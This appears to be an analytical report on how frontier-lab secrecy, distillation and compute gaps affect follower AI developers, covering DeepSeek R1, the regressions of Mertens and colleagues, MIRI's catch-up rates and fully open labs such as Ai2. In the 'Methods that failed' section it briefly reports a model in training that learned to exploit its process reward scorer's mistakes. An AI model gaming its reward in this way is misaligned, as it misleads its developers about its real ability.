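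DeepSeek published R1's main settings, the size of each dataset and the cost of the final runs, though it gave the cost only in the revised paper in September 2025. It did not publish its full training data, so R1 is not a fully open model. Two months before R1, Ai2 had already rewarded automatically checked answers in the last stage of training Tülu 3. DeepSeek showed how much this kind of reward could achieve with a much stronger base model and a long training run.

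### Methods that failed

DeepSeek also described two approaches that hadn't worked. One used *process reward models*, networks that score each step of the reasoning as well as the final result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge automatically whether it was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer to stop this took extra compute.

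The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program used to play Go. The model explores many possible continuations, and a second network estimates which are promising. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train the second network to estimate accurately enough. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures didn't prove either approach useless.

Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used step-by-step rewards or tree search, and the available clues supported this guess. OpenAI had earlier published a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and had hired Noam Brown, who was known for poker programs that search ahead. The o1 announcement also mentioned a "learned scoring function" that chose among 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, raising the score to 93 per cent. That function scored finished attempts, but a reader might easily have taken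 it as a hint about training.

OpenAI's silence may therefore have led some followers to try the wrong methods. If o1 learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, OpenAI could have spared them that work by saying so in one sentence. The time lost is hard to estimate because OpenAI hasn't confirmed what it rewarded, and DeepSeek didn't report when it tried the failed methods or how much they cost. Some of the attempts may have come before o1.

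A trial on small models could also have misled a follower. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful gains on AIME, but the approach worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. This weakens the argument that capable teams can rediscover methods cheaply. The base model mattered too. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

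### How quickly others reproduced reasoning

Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, in November 2024. It scored 50.0 per cent on AIME, a maths competition, in DeepSeek's tests, above the 44.6 per cent that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it scored 54.5 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for o1-preview. Alibaba had matched o1-preview in competition maths within about 11 weeks of its release, but not more broadly.

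Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after the o1 announcement. If this is true, secrecy barely delayed one frontier lab. A university group would not have had Anthropic's base models, compute or contacts.

The release date of DeepSeek's R1 probably depended more on its base model, V3, than on the lack of a paper explaining OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. The main reinforcement learning runs took less than two weeks in total, with 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1 on 512 chips. If OpenAI had published a full recipe in September, DeepSeek could have practised on its older V2 model, but it would still have needed V3 to match o1. A paper could hardly have brought R1 forward by more than a few weeks, unless V3 was ready long before its release.

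DeepSeek says R1's training cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3's final run. This figure excludes trials, such as those on a 30-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates total training compute, including pretraining, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It calls the o1 figure a speculative guess and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects pretraining and doesn't show that DeepSeek's reasoning method was ten times as efficient.

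The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* fit this interpretation. The paper uses OpenAI's own figures for the December 2024 version of o1 because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from China.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
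| Obscure facts (SimpleQA, %) | 38.2 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1 about matched o1 on competition mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. It trailed o1 by 17 points on questions about obscure facts, where V3 had already trailed GPT-4o by 13. Models learn such facts mainly in pretraining, so an OpenAI paper on reasoning would not have helped DeepSeek much there.

Researchers who followed DeepSeek did have a paper to work from. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Nobody has measured how much sooner these researchers got results than they would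 have from the o1 announcement alone.

Epoch AI also cites RoseTTAFold, a copy of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 that academics built within seven months, knowing only an outline of the original's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2. It probably used about half as much compute, so the missing details may not explain the whole gap.

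### Training on another lab's outputs

Followers can also learn from a closed model by distilling it, which in practice means training on text it generates. Distillation originally meant training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token, but customers of a closed model usually can't see all of these.

In January 2025, press reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek responded that September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. They acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web pages, some of them written by AI. In the revised paper,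 they added that some of these pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, but that DeepSeek had not included them deliberately.

Sun called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", but outsiders can't check it without the training data. The trial with Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model partly supports the denial. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have learned from o1's outputs, but reinforcement learning still improved it. However, its final score of 22.3 per cent was far below R1-Zero's 77.9, so the trial can't rule out that AI-written web pages helped V3.

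More accusations followed in February 2026. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature* came five months earlier and concerned only R1, so it does not answer these accusations.

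The accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders can't inspect their records. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the dispute in a long-running argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, since labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to rivals using Claude this way without permission.

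Some researchers look for traces of distillation in a model's vocabulary, since a model trained on another's text tends to overuse the same words. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis, which could be read as showing that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch isn't sure how much weight this deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

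### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek's experiments are better evidence of how useful a model's outputs are for training other models. It trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning text that its own models had produced. Epoch AI tabulated the results for the Alibaba models, and the programming scores here come from *DeepSeek-R1*.

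| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
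| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Performance transferred best on the competition problems in MATH-500, where the smallest model kept most of R1's score. It kept only about a third of R1's AIME score and a quarter of its programming score, and did little better than chance on GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter model solved far more AIME problems than GPT-4o, which solved 9.3 per cent, and roughly matched it on GPQA. The two smallest models started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so the table probably understates how much general ability a small model loses.

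Epoch AI describes these models as learning from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on generated text. Any customer could do the same with a model that displays its reasoning. The 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, roughly 0.03 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 40.2 on programming. The version distilled from R1 scored 72.6 and 57.2 without any reinforcement learning of its own. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which a follower doesn't have to pay if another lab has already made it.

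This suggests that o1's hidden reasoning text would have been very useful to followers, perhaps more useful than a description of the method. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,000 tokens, including the reasoning, while o1's customers received only the answer and a summary. The advantage lasted only until January 2025, when anyone could run R1 and collect its full reasoning for free.

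Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The estimate assumes 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Nathan Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 work, thinks this amount of text could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

Distilled models often do worse outside the tasks they learned from, much as earlier imitations of ChatGPT copied its style but not its knowledge. OpenAI's smaller, cheaper "mini" models tend to be worse at recalling facts. But users can find the loss hard to see, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

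Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get close to frontier abilities with several times less compute, but that this saving is too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It also thinks a follower needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation can therefore explain some of how followers keep up, but probably not all of it.

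### Models that followers cannot use

In 2026 frontier labs kept some of their strongest models internal or gave only selected users access. This withholds more from followers than not publishing a technical report, because they lose access to the model's outputs as well as its method. They can't test the model, train on its text or use it to judge their own models' answers.

Labs cite safety as one reason for withholding work. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argued in late 2026 that labs will have to stop releasing their best models because they can't reliably stop a determined user from extracting dangerous knowledge from them. It cites Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who said he had "specific information" that labs were holding back major results in cryptography. The article is an opinion piece that draws partly on rumour. Followers would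 lose access to the same things whether a lab withheld them for safety or to protect its lead.

If a lab limits access to a model but announces it and its scores, rivals still learn what is possible, as Google and DeepMind did from GPT-3. They don't learn this if the lab says nothing about the model.

Followers would probably lose least in mathematics and programming, where R1's method needs only a good base model, enough compute and problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that pure reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. For those tasks, followers depend more on examples and judgements, which they must buy from people or get from another model.

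ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers' lag would roughly double without the advantages of following closely. That is a rough upper limit on how much restricted release could slow them, since restricted release would not remove all of those advantages. Followers can also train on the outputs of whichever strong model is still on sale, so one lab restricting its best model would slow them little if a rival sells something nearly as good. The effect would be much larger if all the leading labs restricted their best models.

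## Whether compute or knowledge holds followers back

Followers are short of both compute and knowledge. The effects of the two shortages are hard to separate, because better methods reduce the compute needed, and more compute lets followers run more experiments to find better methods.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate them statistically. The three MIT researchers gathered the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted one equation to all of them:

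*ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε*

- *y* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for guessing. The left side is the *log-odds* of that score, which is 0 at 50 per cent, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about −2.2 at 10 per cent.
- β₀ is a constant, the starting point for a small developer's model in the earliest period.
- *c* is training compute, six times the parameters times the tokens. The researchers estimate β at 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
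- δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in. It stands for progress that the whole field shared.
- ν depends only on the developer. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

The compute multiplier *M = 10^(effect / β)* is how many times more compute would have raised the score as much as a given period or developer effect. For models from July 2024 onwards, δ is 0.692, so *M* is 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or about 7.5. Reaching a given score took about 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. The middle period's effect is almost the same (0.702), so the whole gain had arrived by the first half of 2024, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that shared progress stopped then.

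Compute explains 32 per cent of the differences in score across all the models and 45 per cent among the ten major developers, while developer effects explain 14 to 18 per cent. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. The best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, so a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods looks small by comparison.

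Suppose a frontier model scores 50 per cent, which is a log-odds of 0. By this coefficient, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be at −0.79, a score of 31 per cent. If the follower instead used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the frontier developer, the advantage the researchers estimate for DeepSeek over small developers, its log-odds would rise by 0.28 and its score would reach only 38 per cent. To match the frontier model, it would need methods ten times as efficient.

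Even the 2.3 figure is uncertain, because the standard error on DeepSeek's effect is 0.224, nearly as large as the effect. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage.

### Errors in the compute figures

Closed labs don't publish their training compute, so the researchers took estimates for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a third-party website. They acknowledge that these are very uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, looks much too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on the final runs of its released models, GPT-4.5 included, at about $500 million. At $1.50 per chip-hour, with chips running at 35 per cent of their top speed, the favourable ends of the ranges Denain and Wu use for two Chinese companies, that money buys

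*(5 × 10⁸ / 1.5) × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations,*

a tenth of the figure in the regression. Correcting this wouldn't overturn the frontier result. Compute would then account for about 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. It would also help explain why GPT-4.5 appears so inefficient in the study, since a model whose compute is overstated will look wasteful.

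The figure for DeepSeek-V3 matters more. Mertens and colleagues list it as 10²⁵·⁸ operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵. The formula gives that result only if one counts all the model's parameters. Counting only the parameters used for each token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The researchers repeated their analysis without the third-party estimates to check whether these were driving the result. DeepSeek-V3 was then the best model, at 73.2 per cent, and they attributed a gain of 1.5 in log-odds since Llama 2 to compute. Using the lower figure, V3 had only about four times Llama 2's compute, which is worth 0.5. The two models' scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds, so compute would explain about a quarter of the improvement. (The published table gives the total as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but its parts add up to 1.2.) This correction is rough, because fixing the data would also change β. But V3 is the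 strongest follower in the data whose recipe is public, and by this estimate most of its improvement came from better methods and data.

The sample also contains far fewer independent training runs than its 809 models suggest, because many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Just 211 base models account for 770 of the entries. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models, including o1. When they put these back, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less. β is also smaller for big models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models it is 0.467, so a follower with a tenth of the compute would score 39 per cent in the example above, not 31.

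### What a developer's advantage is made of

The developer effects are an imperfect measure of secrets. Mertens and colleagues say they can reflect good data, engineering skill and stronger "teacher" models that write training text, as well as private techniques. They may also reflect training aimed at the kinds of questions used in tests. Microsoft's estimated efficiency is 60 times that of small developers, a gap that secrets alone are unlikely to explain. Its small Phi models are well known for being trained on synthetic text.

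The study's estimates are least precise for the labs that people most suspect of having secrets. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be anything from no advantage to several hundredfold. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. A secret that lasts only a few months is also counted in ε, the unexplained remainder, instead of the developer's fixed effect, and ε is the largest share at 47 per cent. Among models from the same developer, the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as the 10th, so companies evidently struggle to get the same value from what they know each time.

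The study's frontier result also concerns labs trying to reach a score nobody has reached, whereas followers try to match an existing score, usually with less compute. Methods matter more for that second task. In 2023 Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 per cent after about 10²³·¹ operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0 per cent with about 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction to which developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the reduction grows to nearly 8,000-fold.

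So proprietary technique matters most below the frontier, where followers are. But 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro is a very low score, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have models much closer to the frontier.

### The tenfold gap

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that what a follower can learn from frontier labs probably won't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it didn't rule this out. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute for research and for running its models. MiniMax spent $180 million in the first nine months of the year and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, spent $192 million in the first six, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts. At those rates, the two together would spend about $620 million in a full year, an eleventh of Anthropic's total. The gap may have grown since, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third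 quarter of 2026 alone.

The crux of Epoch's argument is symmetry. If a trick doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, so a follower gains ground only from things that help it more than they help the leader. Epoch considers three:

1. *Inventing better methods.* Scarcity may push followers to take risks on efficient designs, as DeepSeek did with its attention layers. But testing ideas takes compute, and frontier labs can pay for the best researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.
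2. *Copying the leaders' methods.* Staff and ideas move in both directions, and frontier labs also read followers' papers. Even a company that understood a rival's model on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own.
3. *Training on the leaders' outputs.* Epoch thinks this could save several times the compute, but not ten times.

Only the second point bears on publication, and it is weaker for withheld results than for knowledge in general, because a frontier lab already knows its own secrets. Publishing them would help followers and rival frontier labs but not the lab itself, which is the kind of asymmetric gain Epoch is looking for. Epoch also cites a finding from innovation economics that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms in a similar field raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Epoch admits that this isn't directly comparable, and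 market value is a poor guide to how much compute a training recipe would save.

The argument establishes that a follower with a tenth of the compute probably can't lead, but not whether it would have been four months behind or eight. That difference matters for estimating how much the missing papers slowed followers.

### What it costs to repeat a trial

Epoch's best evidence that copying is not enough is how much followers still spend on experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released.

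| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

"Everything else" covers small-scale trials, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works, and so should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. Without its video model, Hailuo 02, MiniMax's share for final runs drops to about 12 per cent, though this is an underestimate because some of its other research spending also went on video. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion, because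 they have only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

Z.ai spends the same share on experiments as OpenAI, despite being far behind it. It may have to rediscover what worked because the leaders no longer publish it, or it may be doing new research of its own. The accounts don't show which.

They do allow a calculation of what a published result could be worth. Suppose a company spends a share *f* of its research compute on final runs, and papers would spare it a share *r* of the rest. If it put the savings into the final runs, their compute would grow by a factor of

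*1 + r × (1 − f) / f*

| Share of other spending that papers would spare | MiniMax's final runs | Z.ai's final runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times as large | 1.7 times |
| 25% | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4.6 times |

Knowledge and compute are therefore partly interchangeable. A follower that has to repeat the leader's failed trials has less compute left for other work. Final runs use such a small part of the total compute that avoiding even a tenth of the trials would free a useful amount. Compute can also substitute for knowledge. Meta matched GPT-4 with a plain dense design, using about eleven times the operations that DeepSeek-V3 later needed.

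Nobody knows the right value of *r*, and the table errs on the side of overstating how much publication would save. Whatever OpenAI published, a follower would need just as much synthetic data and work on unrelated products, and it would still have to repeat some trials on its own data and chips. An *r* of one half looks implausibly high for a company like Z.ai. A tenth to a quarter seems more reasonable, but that is a guess.

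The compute needed to rediscover a method also varies widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Almost any follower would have enough compute to rediscover those. Among the innovations that used significant resources, though, the compute needed has doubled each year. Barnett's list contains only published methods, so it may leave out the compute-intensive ones that labs have most reason to hide.

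Some methods are more useful to a lab that already has plenty of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two such methods could account for most of the efficiency gains measured between 2017 and 2023: the switch from older networks called LSTMs to Transformers, and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Transformers needed 6.3 times less compute than LSTMs at 10¹⁵ operations in the 2025 paper's experiments, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

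Google and DeepMind published both of those innovations. If a frontier lab has since found a third and kept it secret, that would mainly hurt well-funded followers such as Meta and have little effect on university groups.

### How fast the compute bill falls

A follower can also wait, since the compute needed to match a given model falls every year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published an estimate of the rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several score thresholds on Artificial Analysis's index, the paper tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score and fits a trend over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median threshold and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent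 interval from 2 to 200.

This *catch-up* rate differs from the roughly threefold yearly gain from better pretraining that earlier studies found. Followers benefit from things a leader can't use to advance the frontier, such as training on a stronger model's output and knowing that a result is possible. MIRI kept distilled models in the data for that reason.

As a check, the researcher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of its training compute and scored higher. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it needs more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

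Individual thresholds gave yearly rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which is a reason for caution about the method. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that later models are better tuned to the benchmarks, and that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, set the starting point too high. The researcher repeated the calculation without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median. The main critic still thought the estimate was too high, but agreed that threefold was too low.

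If the compute needed falls by a factor of *R* each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs *12 / log₁₀(R)* months to make up the difference.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Months to offset a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Earlier studies of pretraining | 25 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 12 |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median | 10 |
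| 20-fold | MIRI's overall view | 9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 7 |

Moonshot did better than any of these. Its Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score within six months on about an eleventh of the estimated compute, a rate above 100-fold a year. Measured lags for open models, mostly four to eight months, are also at or below the bottom of the table. Although compute seems to account for the whole lag, secrecy may still have lengthened it, because the MIRI data run from 2023 to 2025, after the leading labs had stopped explaining their models. The rate already includes any delay that secrecy caused, and it might have been higher with more papers.

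The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much compute inside knowledge would save. Shlegeris guessed that a job at a frontier lab would put him about 2.5 months ahead, which at 20-fold a year equals a 1.9-fold saving in compute. That would help a follower noticeably but wouldn't close a tenfold gap.

Epoch AI suspects that much of the yearly gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a follower would get less of that gain from reading a paper, because it would still have to buy or generate the data.

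### What Chinese developers say holds them back

Liang Wenfeng blamed chip controls in 2024 and was saying much the same in 2026. Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports leaked minutes of a meeting with investors in which he called resources the biggest gap with the United States and the source of the differences in talent, models and applications. DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had got comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. At MIRI's 20-fold rate, a twentieth of the compute would by itself put a company 12 months behind, the low end of DeepSeek's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, given how wide MIRI's interval is.

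Liang said in the minutes that training a model as large as he believed the top American ones to be, with 800 billion active parameters per token, would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950s, according to Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia*. DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's older H series. No technical report from OpenAI would make up for that shortage, though DeepSeek might conclude from a good one that it didn't need so large a model.

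Liang was speaking to people whose money he wanted for chips, so he had a strong incentive to call chips the bottleneck. He is also poorly placed to judge what knowledge he lacks, since he can't know all the techniques his rivals have kept secret. Still, he could have said that the closed labs knew something he didn't, and he instead said there was no gap in people.

Events in November 2026 come closer to a test, because Chinese developers lost some access to both compute and distillation at about the same time. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. One source told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of those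 safeguards (Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. An insider at Moonshot, which rents most of its compute abroad, said the usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if the company lost that access entirely.

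Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that losing access to frontier models' outputs hurts post-training, which delays the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing compute hurts the big pretraining runs. The Reuters report relies on anonymous sources, and the forecasts for 2027 could be wrong. If the sources and forecasts are right, neither compute nor access to those outputs fully replaces the other, and a lab short of both has to wait.

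Z.ai also tried to get around the problem with a better design. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said the new design matched models three or four times the size. Only Z.ai has made that claim so far. Moonshot also attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in architecture, not distillation. The Business Times' sources dispute this in part. One said the company had begun training on outputs from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to get.

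## Whether fully open labs can replace frontier publication

A few labs still release fully open models, and they could supply much of what OpenAI and Google stopped publishing. That depends on how much they find out, how soon, and whether their findings hold for models much larger than their own.

### What an outsider can repeat

Two models with 32 billion parameters show the difference between open-weight and fully open. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B in April 2025 with its weights and a technical report. That November, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind Tülu 3, released Olmo 3 Think 32B. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the release includes the data for every training stage, the code, the training logs, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.

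| What an outsider might want to do | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Run or adapt the finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Redo the post-training from the pretrained model | No, Alibaba did not release one at this size | Yes, with Ai2's data and code |
| See what each training stage changed | No | Yes, from the checkpoints |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | No | Yes |
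| Repeat pretraining with a different data mixture | No | Yes, for about a million H100-hours |

Few groups can afford the last row, so Ai2 also released a 150-billion-token sample of its pretraining data for smaller trials.

The checkpoints are already useful to people who could not train such a model themselves. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training and users' dialects, uses six Olmo models, each saved before and after the main post-training stages.

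Hidden data can also mislead researchers. Outsiders used Qwen models for most of their early work on reinforcement learning, and Alibaba keeps the pretraining data for those models private. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies suggesting that if a model has already seen the test questions, rewarding it for the wrong things can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers. A researcher who can't see the data may credit a new method for a gain that came from memorisation.

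### The labs that publish everything

| Lab | What it is | Main fully open language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | A non-profit in Seattle | Olmo 3 (2025), up to 32 billion parameters |
| Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) | Part of a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi | K2 Horizon (2026), 0.9 to 375 billion |
| Marin | A Stanford project | Marin (2025), 8 and 32 billion |
| Apertus | A Swiss public consortium | Apertus (2025), 8 and 70 billion |
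| Hugging Face | A company that hosts open models | SmolLM3 (2025), 3 billion |
| EleutherAI | A research group that began with volunteers | Pythia (2023), up to 12 billion |

IFM has the largest models. MBZUAI (2026), the university that runs it, announced six K2 Horizon models on 3 September and said each came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. That was premature for the largest model. IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists the final checkpoint as released and the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as still to come. Until IFM releases those, the 375-billion-parameter model is only open-weight. The smaller models are further along, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists intermediate checkpoints as already available.

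Complete releases are rare. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none gave the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI.

### Choosing pretraining data

Pretraining data is a good test of what open labs can replace, because frontier labs disclose very little about it. Most of the raw material is public. Common Crawl, a free archive, has been copying web pages since 2007. Developers keep secret how they choose which pages to use. Junk text makes a model worse, but a strict filter may leave too little to train on.

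Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, worked through these choices one at a time at Hugging Face. For each option they trained small models that differed only in their data, then compared the average scores on eight standard tests. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and typically saw 28 billion tokens, or 350 billion for some of the longer runs. They trained more than 70 models in about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. They found the following:

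1. **Extracting the text.** Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text, but it is full of menus and boilerplate. Models did better on text that the team extracted from the original pages.
2. **Basic filters.** Removing adult sites, pages in other languages and repetitive text raised scores and left 36 trillion tokens.
3. **Removing duplicates.** Removing near-copies across all 96 snapshots of the web left 4 trillion tokens and barely helped. Removing them within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion and worked better.
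4. **Further rules.** Dropping lines that did not end in punctuation gave the largest gain of any single rule borrowed from an older dataset, C4, but removed about 30 per cent of the text. The team's own combination of filters scored higher and removed less.

The result on duplicates surprised the team. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting any text they had already seen. This removed up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest snapshots and left mostly pages that never reappeared, including many advertisements and lists of keywords. For one snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the remaining text did worse than one trained on the deleted text. Anyone who assumed that removing more duplicates is always better could have made the same mistake.

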